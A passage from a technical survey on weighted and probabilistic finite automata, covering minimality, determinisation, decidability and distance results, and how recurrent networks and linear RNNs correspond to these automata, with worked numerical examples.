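For the two-source example, one can choose the prefixes ε and a. The row of ε is the first chosen row, so the initial weights are (1, 0). Reading an a from the first state leads to the row of a, which is the second chosen row. Reading an a from the second state leads to the row of aa, which is −1/8 of the first row plus 3/4 of the second. The resulting WFA is:

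| State | Initial weight | Stopping weight | Transitions on a |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 1 | 5/8 | to a: 1 |
| a | 0 | 7/32 | to ε: −1/8; to a: 3/4 |

For the string aa, the WFA computes −1/8 × 5/8 + 3/4 × 7/32 = 11/128, the correct value. It gives every string the same value as the two-state PFA, although it has a negative weight and its states do not correspond to the two sources. Balle and colleagues give a theorem stating that any two minimal WFAs for the same function differ only by a change of basis, an invertible matrix that mixes the states. Here the rows of that matrix are the PFA's running vectors after the two chosen prefixes, (1/2, 1/2) and (1/4, 1/8). The function therefore fixes the number of states in a minimal WFA, but the individual states and weights depend on an arbitrary choice of basis. This is a problem for anyone who wants to inspect an extracted WFA state by state.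 The minimal PDFA avoids it because its states are the residuals.

Some functions have infinite rank. Li and colleagues mention the function that is 1 on strings of the form aⁿbⁿ (n a's followed by n b's) and 0 on all others. A distribution can also have infinite rank, such as one that gives aⁿbⁿ the probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. In both cases, if we take the rows for a, aa, aaa and so on and the columns for b, bb, bbb and so on, only the diagonal entries are nonzero. These rows are linearly independent, so no WFA can compute either one exactly.

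A minimal WFA never has more states than a minimal PDFA for the same distribution. Prefixes with the same residual have proportional rows in the Hankel matrix, so its rank cannot exceed the number of residuals. The smallest PFA lies between the two in size, because every PDFA is a PFA and every PFA is a WFA, but no comparable formula gives its size. Denis, Esposito and Habrard point out in *Learning rational stochastic languages* that PFAs, unlike WFAs, have no minimal normal form.

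### Four nested classes of distributions

Denis and Esposito sort the distributions that WFAs can compute into four classes, each strictly larger than the one before. The classes differ in how a finite list of distributions accounts for all the residuals:

| Class | Each residual is | Automaton |
|---|---|---|
| Finitely many residuals | on a finite list | PDFA |
| Finitely generated residuals | a weighted average of a fixed finite list of residuals | PFA in which every state generates a residual |
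| All PFA distributions | a weighted average of a finite list of distributions that need not be residuals | PFA |
| All WFA distributions | a linear combination of finitely many residuals, possibly with negative coefficients | WFA |

For the PFA class, what remains of each distribution on the list after any symbol must also be a weighted average of distributions on the list. Otherwise the automaton would have no suitable states to move to.

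A small PFA separates the first two classes. It has one start state and only one symbol:

| State | Initial weight | Stopping weight | Transitions on a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | to 2: 1/2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | to 1: 1/2; to 2: 1/2 |

State 1 generates the residual after the empty prefix, and state 2 generates the residual after a. Every later residual is a weighted average of these two, so the residuals are finitely generated, but there are infinitely many of them. The stopping probabilities after zero, one, two, three, four and five a's are 1/2, 0, 1/4, 1/6, 1/5 and 3/16. Denis and Esposito show that the sequence converges to (3 − √5)/4, or about 0.191. A convergent sequence with only finitely many values must eventually equal its limit. This one never does, because every stopping probability is rational and the limit is irrational, so it takes infinitely many values and there are infinitely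 many residuals.

The two-source example separates the second class from the third. Each of its residuals is a weighted average of half and quarter, and the weight on half rises through 1/2, 2/3, 4/5 and 8/9 as the prefix grows, but never reaches 1. If finitely many residuals generated all the others, one of them would have the largest weight on half, and no average of them could exceed it. But a longer prefix always gives a residual with a larger weight. The two sources do generate all the residuals, but neither is a residual, because an observer who sees only a's never becomes certain which source produced them.

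This matters for learning because counting what follows each prefix in a sample of text gives direct evidence about residuals. Denis and Esposito use this to explain why most learning results concern PDFAs and other automata whose states are closely related to residuals. In general, the states of a PFA may be distributions that never occur on their own in the data.

To separate PFAs from WFAs, one needs a distribution that requires negative weights. Denis and Esposito's distribution based on the squared difference between the numbers of a's and b's is one example, and its proof depends on which strings have probability zero. Denis, Esposito and Habrard give a family of examples over a single letter, where the obstacle is different. Each WFA in the family has three states. Two of them together hold a vector that rotates by a fixed angle with each a, and all three shrink by half at each step.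 The weights that perform the rotation include negative numbers for most angles. With an angle of one radian, a member of this family gives a string of n a's the probability

C · (1 + cos n) / 2ⁿ

where C, about 0.330, makes the probabilities sum to one. The probabilities for zero to five a's are approximately 0.660, 0.254, 0.048, 0.0004, 0.007 and 0.013, so a string of five a's is more than 30 times as likely as a string of three.

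Denis and colleagues prove that no PFA can generate such a distribution when the angle is an irrational fraction of a full turn, such as one radian. Because a PFA's weights are non-negative, any oscillation it produces over a single letter must repeat after a whole number of steps if it does not fade relative to the overall decline, and this oscillation never repeats exactly.

If the angle is a rational fraction of a full turn, the oscillation repeats and a PFA can generate it, but the PFA may need many states. For any N, Denis and colleagues find a three-state WFA whose distribution requires a PFA with at least N states. Negative weights can therefore make an automaton much smaller even when they are not necessary.

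Researchers in other fields have found the same gap. *Quantum Tensor Networks, Stochastic Processes, and Weighted Automata* (Srinivasan, Miller and colleagues, 2020) compares WFAs with models from machine learning and quantum physics that use the same matrix products under different names. It cites Jaeger's (2000) "probability clock", a process that a finite model with real parameters can represent but no finite hidden Markov model can.

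### Why weighted automata cannot always be made deterministic

For automata that only accept or reject, nondeterminism does not let a finite automaton recognise any more languages. The standard way to make a nondeterministic automaton deterministic is to treat each set of states it could be in after a prefix as one state of a new automaton. An automaton with n states has at most 2ⁿ such sets, so the new automaton is finite.

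A deterministic equivalent of a weighted automaton has to track the relative weights of the possible states as well as which states are possible. In the two-source example, both states are possible after every prefix, but the ratio of the weight of half to the weight of quarter doubles with each a. A deterministic automaton would need a separate state for each ratio. Svete and Cotterell call it well known that some PFAs have no deterministic equivalent, citing Mohri (1997).

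Denis and Esposito left open whether an algorithm can decide if a given WFA or PFA has an equivalent PDFA. In *Computing the linear hull*, Bell and Smertnig (2022) showed that an algorithm can decide whether a WFA has an equivalent deterministic WFA if its weights come from a number field, which covers all automata with rational weights. Their result also answers the question for PDFAs, because a deterministic WFA that computes a probability distribution has finitely many residuals.

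Their criterion is that a minimal WFA has an equivalent deterministic automaton exactly when all its running vectors lie on finitely many lines through the origin. Vectors on the same line differ only by a scaling factor, so they lead to the same residual and can share a state. In the two-source example, the vectors (1/2, 1/2), (1/4, 1/8), (1/8, 1/32) and so on all lie on different lines, which confirms that no deterministic equivalent exists. When one exists, Bell and Smertnig's algorithm constructs it.

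Even a positive answer may be of little practical use. Bell and Smertnig give no bound on the running time of their algorithm, and the number of lines can reach 2ᵈ⁻¹ × d! for an automaton with d states and two symbols. For ten states, that is about 1.9 billion lines, compared with at most 1,024 sets of states for an unweighted automaton of the same size.

A PDFA extracted from a source with infinitely many residuals is therefore an approximation, however many states it has. How good it can be depends on the distribution. For the two-source example, consider a PDFA with six states. The first five give the exact next-token probabilities after zero to four a's, and the sixth returns to itself on a with probability 1/2 and otherwise stops. The PDFA's next-token probabilities are never wrong by more than 0.008, and it gives every string a probability within 3.2% of the true one. Each additional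 state in the chain roughly halves both errors, because the residuals converge.

The residuals of the rotating example do not converge. The probability of stopping keeps moving between 0 and 0.75 as the string grows, and no two prefixes have the same residual. With a single letter, a PDFA that gives every string a positive probability is a chain of states that leads into a loop. Each state in the loop stands for infinitely many prefixes, whose true stopping probabilities come arbitrarily close to every value between 0 and 0.75. The state has only one stopping probability, so it is wrong by more than 0.37 for some of these prefixes, however many states the PDFA has.

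However, the large errors can be confined to long prefixes. A chain of 20 states can match the distribution exactly for every string shorter than 20 letters, and fewer than one string in a million is longer than that. A PDFA can therefore be an excellent approximation for typical strings and a poor one for rare prefixes, so it may be enough for predicting ordinary behaviour but not for guaranteeing an error bound on every input.

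The approximation is also not unique. A natural way to obtain a finite PDFA is to merge prefixes whose next-token probabilities differ by no more than a chosen tolerance. Carrasco and colleagues point out that this relation is not transitive. In the two-source example with a tolerance of 0.05, the empty prefix (0.375) matches a (0.417), and a matches aa (0.450), but the empty prefix does not match aa. Merging a with the empty prefix gives a different automaton from merging it with aa.

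## What can be computed about an automaton that cannot be computed about a network?

An extracted automaton usually only approximates its network, but people can calculate with it exactly. They can find the probability that an output belongs to an infinite set of strings, or prove that two automata give every string the same value. Several such questions are undecidable for recurrent networks in general. A few questions are hard even for automata, including how far apart two of them are.

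### Totals, prefixes and regular sets

To find the total mass α · d of a WFA with n states, one solves the n linear equations d = β + M · d, which takes about n³ steps with Gaussian elimination. The completion vector d also gives the probability that a string begins with a prefix u:

p(u…) = α · A(u) · d

The product of the first two factors is the running vector after u. In a PFA every entry of d is 1, so the prefix probability is the sum of the running vector's entries. In the two-source example the vector after aa is (1/8, 1/32), so the probability that a string begins with aa is 1/8 + 1/32 = 5/32.

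The equations can have a solution even when the sum is infinite. *Identity Testing for Stochastic Languages* (Agarwal, Singh and Thakkar, 2025) gives an automaton over {a, b} whose value for a string of length l is the number of a's divided by kˡ. With k = 4, the values sum to 1. With k = 1, the value is the number of a's and the sum is infinite, but the equations still give a total of 1. The error shows in d, which has an entry of −1. If all weights are non-negative and the equations have a unique solution with no negative entries, the sum converges and the solution is correct.

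Denis and Esposito prove that even when an automaton has negative weights, one can check in polynomial time whether its values sum to one. Whether all the values are non-negative is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers correctly in every case.

A regular set is a set of strings that some DFA recognises, such as all strings that contain a banned word. To find its probability, one combines the weighted automaton and the DFA into a product automaton, whose states are pairs with one state from each machine. Each pair keeps the stopping weight of its weighted-automaton state if its DFA state is accepting, and otherwise has a stopping weight of zero. Strings in the set therefore keep their values, all others get zero, and the total mass of the product is the probability of the set.

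For the probability that the two-source example generates an even number of a's, the DFA has the states "even" and "odd". Let h₀ and h₁ be the probabilities of finishing at "even" when the source is half and the DFA is currently at "even" or "odd". Let q₀ and q₁ be the same for quarter. Then:

h₀ = 1/2 + 1/2 · h₁ and h₁ = 1/2 · h₀

q₀ = 3/4 + 1/4 · q₁ and q₁ = 1/4 · q₀

The solution has h₀ = 2/3 and q₀ = 4/5. Each source is equally likely, so the answer is 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 4/5 = 11/15, or about 0.733. Sampling strings would only estimate this number. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the running time grows with the cube of the product of the automaton's size and the DFA's size. An automaton with 100 states and a DFA with 10 states give 1,000 equations, which an ordinary computer can solve in about a second or less.

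### Equality and minimisation

*Notes on Equivalence and Minimization of Weighted Automata* (Kiefer, 2020) presents a polynomial-time test for whether two WFAs give every string the same value. The test places the automata side by side and reverses the sign of the second one's initial weights, which produces a single WFA that computes the difference between their values. The two automata are equivalent if this difference is zero on every string.

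A string's value is its running vector times β, so if several running vectors each give a value of zero, every linear combination of them does too. The algorithm starts with the empty string and extends strings one symbol at a time, keeping a new string only if its running vector is not a linear combination of those of the strings already kept. If the automata have n₁ and n₂ states, it keeps at most n₁ + n₂ strings, all shorter than n₁ + n₂ symbols. It either finds a string on which the automata differ or proves that none exists. With k symbols, this takes on the order of k(n₁ + n₂)³ arithmetic operations.

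The previous section built a WFA with a negative weight for the two-source example. To compare it with the original PFA, the algorithm starts with these running vectors of the difference automaton:

| String | Running vector | Value |
|---|---|---|
| ε | (1/2, 1/2, −1, 0) | 0 |
| a | (1/4, 1/8, 0, −1) | 0 |
| aa | (1/8, 1/32, 1/8, −3/4) | 0 |

The third vector is 3/4 of the second minus 1/8 of the first, so the algorithm stops there. Checking ε and a is enough to prove that the two automata agree on infinitely many strings.

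Testing whether two automata are equal can be harder without weights. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* notes that the test is polynomial for DFAs but PSPACE-complete for nondeterministic automata, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with polynomial memory. Real-valued weights help because they allow subtraction, which the linear algebra requires. The max-plus semiring, which adds the weights along each path and takes the largest total, has no subtraction, and *On the Complexity of Equivalence and Minimisation for Q-weighted Automata* (2013) points out that equality is undecidable there. The same paper applies equality testing to security by modelling the computation time of an RSA encryption algorithm as a weight in an automaton. Whether an attacker can learn from the timing then depends on whether certain automata are equal.

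Minimisation uses the same idea twice. The first pass replaces the states with a basis of the running vectors that occur. The second does the same with the column vectors A(s) · β, whose entries give the value of the suffix s from each state. Kiefer shows that the result has the fewest possible states and that computing it takes on the order of kn³ operations for n states. For example, if both sources continued with probability 1/2, the running vectors of the PFA would all be multiples of (1/2, 1/2), and the first pass would merge the two states into one.

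The minimal WFA may contain negative weights, so *Stability and Complexity of Minimising Probabilistic Automata* (Kiefer and Wachter, 2014) treats minimisation that must keep the automaton probabilistic as a separate problem. It also gives a WFA minimisation algorithm with guaranteed bounds on rounding errors, which matters when the weights come from a trained network and are not exact fractions.

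### The most probable string and the distance between automata

In a PDFA each string has one path, so a standard shortest-path algorithm finds the most probable string. In a PFA a string's probability can come from many paths. Suppose a PFA generates b along one path with probability 0.4 and a along two paths with probability 0.3 each. The best path gives b, but the most probable string is a, with a total probability of 0.6. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (Chen, Gilroy and colleagues, 2017) lists finding the most probable string as NP-complete for nondeterministic automata, so it has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP.

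A simple search still finds the most probable string eventually. *On the Computation of Distances for Probabilistic Context-Free Grammars (2014)* describes the search for probabilistic grammars, and it also works for PFAs. It goes through the strings in order of length, keeps the most probable one so far, and subtracts the probability of each string from one. Once the highest probability found exceeds what remains, no remaining string can be more probable. In the two-source example this happens immediately, since the empty string has probability 5/8 and only 3/8 remains. In general, the search may have to examine exponentially many strings.

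Distances between distributions pose a similar problem. The total variation distance between p and q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of strings, and it equals half the sum of |p(w) − q(w)| over all strings w. The distance between half and quarter is 1/4, which is the difference for the set containing only the empty string. That string has probability 1/2 under half and 3/4 under quarter.

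The absolute values make the general problem hard, because computing them requires knowing which distribution is larger on each string. Squared differences avoid this, since (p − q)² = p² − 2pq + q², and a WFA can compute each of the three products. For half and quarter, the squared differences sum to 1/3 − 6/7 + 3/5 = 8/105. In *On Computing the Total Variation Distance of Hidden Markov Models* (2018), Kiefer notes that this method takes polynomial time for any fixed even power, but that odd powers are NP-hard even to approximate.

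Kiefer proves that no algorithm can decide whether the total variation distance between two PFAs exceeds a given threshold. The proof starts from a Rabin automaton, which accepts each input string w with some probability r(w). No algorithm can decide, for every such automaton, whether r(w) exceeds 1/2 for some w. From the Rabin automaton, Kiefer constructs two generative automata that produce the same random string w and then a final symbol. For one of the final symbols, the second automaton gives w followed by that symbol a higher probability than the first does exactly when r(w) > 1/2. If no such w exists, the distance equals a number we can calculate in advance, and otherwise it is larger. An algorithm for the threshold question would therefore also decide whether such a w exists.

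One can still approximate the distance to any accuracy, but Kiefer shows that this is #P-hard when the required error may be exponentially small. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the assignments that satisfy a logical formula.

Faster approximations exist when all outcomes have the same fixed length. *Total Variation Distance Estimation through Domain Reduction* (Bhattacharyya, Cormode and colleagues, 2026) gives a randomised polynomial-time algorithm that approximates the total variation distance to within any chosen percentage. It covers mixtures of independent symbols, and automata with non-negative weights that read a fixed tree, which include WFAs on strings of a fixed length. The number of prefixes grows exponentially with length, so the algorithm keeps only a small weighted sample of them, chosen so that the sum of absolute differences stays nearly correct whatever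 symbols follow. The running time grows with the inverse of the error and becomes exponential for exponentially small errors, which is consistent with Kiefer's result. *On Deterministically Computing Total Variation Distance via Zonotope Compression* (Fu, 2026) gives an algorithm without randomness for mixtures of fixed-length Markov chains, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of chains.

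### The same questions about networks

Chen and colleagues study recurrent networks with one layer, rational parameters, a softmax output and the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Their results are much more negative:

| Question | Automata | ReLU recurrent networks |
|---|---|---|
| Do the values of all strings sum to one? | polynomial time | undecidable |
| Do two models agree on every string? | polynomial time | undecidable |
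| What is the smallest equivalent model? | polynomial time for WFAs and PDFAs | undecidable |
| Does any string have a probability above c? | polynomial time for PDFAs, NP-complete for PFAs | undecidable, but decidable if the probabilities sum to one |

These results rest on a 1995 theorem by Siegelmann and Sontag that recurrent networks can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Chen and colleagues construct a network that reads strings of a's and simulates one step of a Turing machine for each a. Until the machine halts, the network assigns probability 1/2 to another a and 1/2 to the end symbol. At the step where the machine halts, the probability of the end symbol rises to about 0.73. If the machine never halts, every string of n a's has probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. An algorithm that could always determine whether such a network computes this distribution could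 therefore determine whether any Turing machine halts, which no algorithm can do.

The distribution in this proof is the source half from the two-source example. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, use a similar construction to compare a network with an automaton. They prove that no algorithm can decide, for every ReLU network, whether it computes the same function as a one-state PDFA that continues with probability 1/2. So no algorithm can compute a distance between such networks and PDFAs, PFAs or WFAs, because a distance of zero would mean the two are equal.

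Checking whether a network and an automaton agree becomes decidable when only strings up to length m are considered, but it is still hard. Marzouk and de la Higuera show that this restricted problem is at least as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time. This holds even when the alphabet has a single symbol and there are only m + 1 strings to check, because m can be enormous even when written with few digits.

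If the network's probabilities are known to sum to one, an algorithm can decide whether the network and a PFA differ by more than c on any single string. It checks strings one by one until the unchecked strings have a total probability of at most c under each model. But the problem is NP-hard even when restricted to strings up to a given length. The proof uses a PFA that picks one clause of a logical formula at random and gives a string of n bits more probability if those bits satisfy the clause. A trivial network gives all strings of n bits the same probability. The largest gap between the two models then depends on how many clauses a single string can satisfy, so finding it would solve a standard NP-complete problem. The problem remains NP-hard even if the network uses only two bits for each parameter and hidden value.

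A network, like a PDFA, has one path for each string, but its most probable string is much harder to find. Chen and colleagues prove that, even for networks whose probabilities sum to one, no computable function of the network's size bounds the length of this string. The problem is NP-complete when restricted to strings of polynomial length. A PDFA avoids this difficulty because many prefixes lead to the same state, so the search can treat them together.

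The undecidability results require numbers of unlimited precision. A real network stores each number in a fixed number of bits, so its hidden state can take only finitely many values. In principle one could check them all, but 50 hidden values of 16 bits each allow 2⁸⁰⁰ combinations, which is too many to check in practice. The theorems also rule out only algorithms that work for every network, so a particular trained network may be much easier to analyse. Marzouk and de la Higuera leave open whether equality is also undecidable for other activation functions, such as the sigmoid.

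### From the automaton back to the network

A calculation on an extracted automaton is exact for the automaton, but it applies to the network only as far as one can bound the difference between the two. Kiefer states that if the total variation distance between two models is at most b, the probabilities they assign to any set of strings differ by at most b.

For example, the six-state PDFA that approximated the two-source example in the previous section has a total variation distance of 1/8192, or about 0.00012, from the true distribution, so any probability calculated on it is correct to within that amount. The PDFA gives a probability of 0.7334 that a string has an even number of a's, and the true value is 0.7333.

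The rule is less useful for rare events. If the distance is at most 0.01 and the automaton generates a banned word with probability 0.0001, the network may generate it with probability as high as 0.0101, about 100 times as often. If the automaton never generates the word, we can conclude only that the network generates it with probability at most 0.01.

A bound on the largest difference in probability for any single string is weaker still. Suppose one model samples uniformly from all 20-bit strings and another samples uniformly from those that start with 0. The probabilities they assign to any string differ by at most about one millionth, but the probability that a string starts with 1 is one half under the first model and zero under the second.

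### Testing a network against an automaton

Since no algorithm can compute the distance for every network, one option is to test statistically whether it is small. An identity test uses random samples from an unknown distribution P to decide whether P is close to a known distribution Q. Agarwal and colleagues introduced such a test for distributions over strings in 2025, and *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) proposes using it on language models. The test needs only strings that the model generates, not its parameters or probabilities.

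The inputs are a reference automaton Q with non-negative weights, samples from the model P, a tolerance ε and an allowed failure probability δ. The test measures the difference by the sum of |P(w) − Q(w)| over all strings, which is twice the total variation distance. In the 2026 version it has three steps:

1. Find a length θ such that Q gives strings longer than θ a total probability below ε/3.
2. Draw samples from P, and reject if more than a fraction ε/3 of them are longer than θ.
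3. Compare the remaining samples with Q, using an existing test for distributions over finitely many outcomes.

The 2026 paper states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the test accepts if the difference is below ε and rejects if it is above ε. This guarantee is too strong, because differences just below and just above ε produce almost identical samples. The finite test in step 3 only separates differences below ε/3 from those above ε, and strings longer than θ can increase the difference by up to about 2ε/3. A safer reading is that the test reliably rejects only when the difference is above 5ε/3, a threshold that also appears in the 2025 paper. It reliably accepts only when the difference is well below ε/3, and it may accept or reject in between.

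The number of samples is of order

√k / ε² + (k / log k) · log(1/δ)

where k is the number of strings of length at most θ. For the two-source example with ε = 0.1, θ = 3 is enough. There are then only four strings to consider, and the first term is 200. With two symbols and θ = 20, k is about two million and each term is roughly 145,000, leaving aside the factor log(1/δ). With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and θ = 10, k is about 10⁴⁷, so no one could collect enough samples. The authors of the 2026 paper acknowledge that they have not been able to try the method on real transformers.

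Acceptance would also give only a coarse bound at ordinary tolerances. With ε = 0.1, a difference of up to 5ε/3 corresponds to a total variation distance of about 0.083, so a probability calculated on the automaton could differ from the network's by that much. Sampling from the network directly is a more efficient way to estimate the frequency of a single event. An identity test, however, covers all events at once, including those that people think of only later.

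## Which neural networks are equivalent to these automata?

For some restricted kinds of neural network, researchers have proved exact correspondences with automata. The matching automaton depends on how the network updates its hidden state and how precisely it stores numbers:

| Network | Automata | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Second-order recurrent network without nonlinearities | WFAs | computes the same functions |
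| Elman network whose hidden values are 0 or 1 | PDFAs | computes the same distributions |
| Elman network with ReLU activations and growing precision | PFAs | computes all their distributions and others |
| Transformer with one-position attention and no position information | PDFAs that cannot count in cycles | computes the same distributions |

### Linear second-order networks and WFAs

An Elman network computes one term from the old hidden state and another from the current symbol, and adds them. A second-order network multiplies the two inputs instead. Each new hidden value is a weighted sum of products:

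h′(j) = z( sum over all i and σ of h(i) · x(σ) · T(i, σ, j) )

Here z is the activation function and T, the transition tensor, is a three-dimensional table of trained weights. The input x is a one-hot vector, with a 1 for the current symbol and a 0 for every other symbol. When the network reads σ, the terms for all other symbols vanish, and only the slice of T that belongs to σ matters. If z leaves its input unchanged, the update is an ordinary matrix multiplication, and the identity

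T(i, σ, j) = A(σ)(i, j)

turns it into h′ = h · A(σ). This is how a WFA updates its running vector.

Rabusseau, Li and Precup (2019) prove in *Connecting Weighted Automata and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning* that any weighted automaton can be converted into an equivalent linear second-order recurrent network, and vice versa, with one hidden unit for each state. In the two-source example, the network's two hidden units hold the same running vector as the PFA. The network outputs the value of the whole string read so far, so its output after one *a* is 7/32, the probability of the string *a*. Next-token probabilities require dividing by the probability of the prefix, which a linear network cannot do.

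The equivalence depends on multiplying the hidden state and the symbol. *On the Role of Depth in the Expressivity of RNNs* (2026) proves that a linear Elman network computes only a linear function of its inputs, however many layers it has. Each symbol therefore contributes to the output independently of the other symbols, so f(aa) + f(bb) = f(ab) + f(ba) for every such network. The even-number PDFA violates this equation because it assigns probability 0.036 to aa and 0.075 to bb, but zero to ab and ba.

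A nonlinear activation function breaks the equivalence, even in a network with one hidden unit. Suppose the unit starts at 1, the only weight is 1, and the activation function is the softsign, x / (1 + |x|). The hidden value after n a's is then 1/(n + 1), so the network computes 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The Hankel matrix of this function is the Hilbert matrix, whose top-left block has a nonzero determinant at every size. Its rank is therefore infinite, and no WFA computes the function. Applying a nonlinear activation function to each unit separately also generally removes the freedom to change basis. As Rabusseau and colleagues note, one can change the basis of the hidden units in a linear second-order network with any invertible matrix and still get the same outputs, as one can with the states of a WFA.

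Linear updates simplify the theory, and some recent language models also use them. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies architectures such as DeltaNet and RWKV-7, whose memory follows the rule S′ = A(x) · S + b(x), where the matrix A(x) and the term b(x) depend on the current input. Designers like this form because matrix products can be grouped in any order, which lets a computer process different parts of a long text in parallel.

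In the first layer, the input is just the current token, so the layer has one matrix A(x) for each token x, as in a WFA. An extra hidden unit that always equals 1 allows the matrix to include the added term. The same method works for input-switched affine networks, an older design with a separate matrix and added term for each symbol. The memory of a single layer is therefore the running vector of a WFA. In one variant that Merrill and colleagues discuss, each column of A(x) has at most one nonzero entry, so each state has at most one successor and the WFA is deterministic. A full model, however, is not a WFA, because it has nonlinear steps between layers and the matrices in higher layers depend on the whole prefix.

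### Step-activation networks and PDFAs

Svete and Cotterell prove that Elman networks with a step activation function, which outputs 1 for positive inputs and 0 otherwise, define exactly the same distributions as PDFAs.

A network with D hidden units, each either zero or one, becomes a PDFA if its 2ᴰ possible hidden vectors are used as states. For each vector and symbol, the network's update rule gives the next vector, which determines the transition. The output layer gives each vector's next-token distribution, which supplies the transition weights. The resulting automaton follows the network step by step, but 50 hidden units already give about 10¹⁵ states, although many of them may be unreachable.

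The other direction extends a construction that Marvin Minsky published in 1954 for automata without weights. The network has one hidden unit for each pair of a state and a symbol. At any time exactly one unit is on, and it records the current state and the symbol that led there. The even-number PDFA has two states and two symbols, so it needs four units. Suppose that it is at "even" after reading a b, and the next symbol is a:

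| Unit | Reachable from "even" in one step | Entered by reading a | Bias | Sum | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| even, a | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| even, b | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| odd, a | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| odd, b | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The first column of numbers comes from the recurrence matrix U and the second from the input matrix V. With a bias of −1, a unit switches on only if both numbers are 1. Because the automaton is deterministic, exactly one unit meets this condition.

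The output matrix has one column for each unit, and since only one unit is on, multiplying by the matrix looks up that unit's column. Svete and Cotterell fill the column with the logarithms of the state's next-token probabilities. The softmax exponentiates these scores, which recovers the probabilities. For the state "odd", the scores are log 0.6 for a, log 0.4 for b and minus infinity for the end symbol.

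A network with one unit for each state would be too simple. The unit for "odd" would have to switch on when the previous state is "even" and the symbol is a, or when the previous state is "odd" and the symbol is b, but stay off for the other two combinations. No weighted sum followed by a step can do this, because the two sums that should be positive have the same total as the two that should not. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) describes the difficulty in terms of matrices. An automaton has a separate transition matrix for each symbol, whereas an Elman network has a single recurrence matrix. Splitting each state according to the last symbol allows the recurrence matrix to contain all the transition matrices.

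The equivalence also implies that no step network can compute the two-source distribution exactly, because that distribution has infinitely many residuals. Svete and Cotterell add that the same reasoning applies to every recurrent network that runs with fixed precision, which they describe as a compact representation of a very large PDFA.

### Why weights make the network larger

D units have 2ᴰ combinations, but not every automaton with N states can fit into about log₂ N units, even without weights. Svete and Cotterell cite a 1995 result by Piotr Indyk that about k√N units are enough for any DFA with N states and k symbols, and that some DFAs need that many. Minsky's construction uses kN units.

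With weights, even the saving from N to √N disappears in general, because the next-token distributions of different states can be completely unrelated. The network must compute all of them with the same output matrix. Consider a step network with two hidden units that generates strings of a's. The difference between its scores for a and for the end symbol is a sum with one fixed number for each unit that is on, so the odds of continuing multiply:

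| Hidden state | Odds of another a | Probability of another a |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 01 | 2 | 2/3 |
| 10 | 3 | 3/4 |
| 11 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 6/7 |

In a step network with two hidden units, one can choose the odds for hidden states 01 and 10 freely, but they determine the odds for 11, and the odds for 00 are always 1. A four-state PDFA whose fourth state continues with probability 0.9 would not fit. In general, D units provide D adjustable numbers for each symbol, and N states with unrelated probabilities require N. For almost every choice of probabilities, a step network therefore needs at least as many hidden units as the PDFA has states.

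Svete and Cotterell reach a lower bound proportional to N by a different argument, which has a gap. They assume that the next-token distributions of the N states can be linearly independent. This is impossible when N is greater than k + 1, because each distribution has only k + 1 entries, one for each symbol and one for the end. In *Lower Bounds on the Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Language Models*, Svete, Nowak and colleagues (2024) give the smaller of N and k + 1 as the bound. The counting argument above avoids the gap for step networks, but it does not extend to hidden units that can take any real value.

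Some large automata still fit into small networks. Svete, Chan and Cotterell (2024) point out in *On Efficiently Representing Regular Languages as RNNs* that a network for an n-gram model can store each of the last n − 1 symbols in binary. A trigram model over 50,000 words then needs 16 bits for each of two words, or 32 hidden units, while a PDFA needs about 2.5 billion states. Bracket languages with limited nesting allow a similar saving. However, the saving applies only to trigram models whose next-word distributions the output layer can compute from those 32 units.

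### ReLU networks and nondeterministic automata

Svete, Nowak and colleagues show that Elman networks can also simulate nondeterministic PFAs if their precision can grow with string length. The networks again have one hidden unit for each pair of a state and a symbol. The units for the latest symbol now hold the PFA's running vector instead of a single 1 marking the current state, and all other units are zero.

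The recurrence matrix contains the PFA's transition weights, so it computes a candidate probability p for every unit. The input matrix adds 1 to the units that belong to the current symbol, and the bias subtracts 1 from all units. Units for the current symbol receive p + 1 − 1 = p. The others receive p − 1, which is never positive because p is at most 1, so the ReLU turns it into zero.

The output layer then converts the running vector into next-token probabilities. In the two-source example, the vector after one a is (1/4, 1/8). Multiplying it by the output matrix gives 5/32 for another a and 7/32 for the end symbol. If the network takes the logarithms of these numbers, the softmax divides each number by their sum and returns the correct probabilities, 5/12 and 7/12. The hidden state represents a distribution over the PFA's states, so the network can remain deterministic.

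This version needs a logarithm in the output layer, and a score of minus infinity wherever the PFA has a probability of zero. Svete and colleagues remove both requirements by accepting a small error. They first add a tiny amount to every weight of the PFA and rescale, so that no probability is zero. They then approximate the logarithm with an ordinary feedforward network. The total variation distance from the original PFA can be made arbitrarily small. Errors accumulate over long strings, but such strings have little total probability.

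The precision assumption matters because the entry for the source quarter is 1/2²ⁿ⁺¹ after n a's, so the number of bits it needs grows in proportion to n. Standard 32-bit floating-point numbers cannot represent positive values below 1/2¹⁴⁹. The entry for quarter therefore becomes zero after 75 a's, and the entry for half becomes zero after 149. The output layer then receives only zeros, which it cannot normalise.

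The order of the additions also matters. If the computer evaluates (p + 1) − 1 from left to right, rounding erases any p of 1/2²⁴ or less, and the whole vector is zero after 23 a's. If it adds 1 and −1 first, p is unchanged. In *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models*, Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud (2026) argue that such details explain the apparent conflict between published results that recurrent networks are as powerful as Turing machines and results that they are finite automata. In one example, a recurrent architecture cannot count modulo an even number in floating-point arithmetic but can with unsigned integers. Their theorems concern accepting and rejecting strings, but the same numerical choices affect probabilities.

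Svete and colleagues note that Elman networks with linearly growing precision can also generate correctly nested brackets of unlimited depth, which no finite automaton, probabilistic or not, can do. Their theorem is therefore only a lower bound on what these networks can compute.

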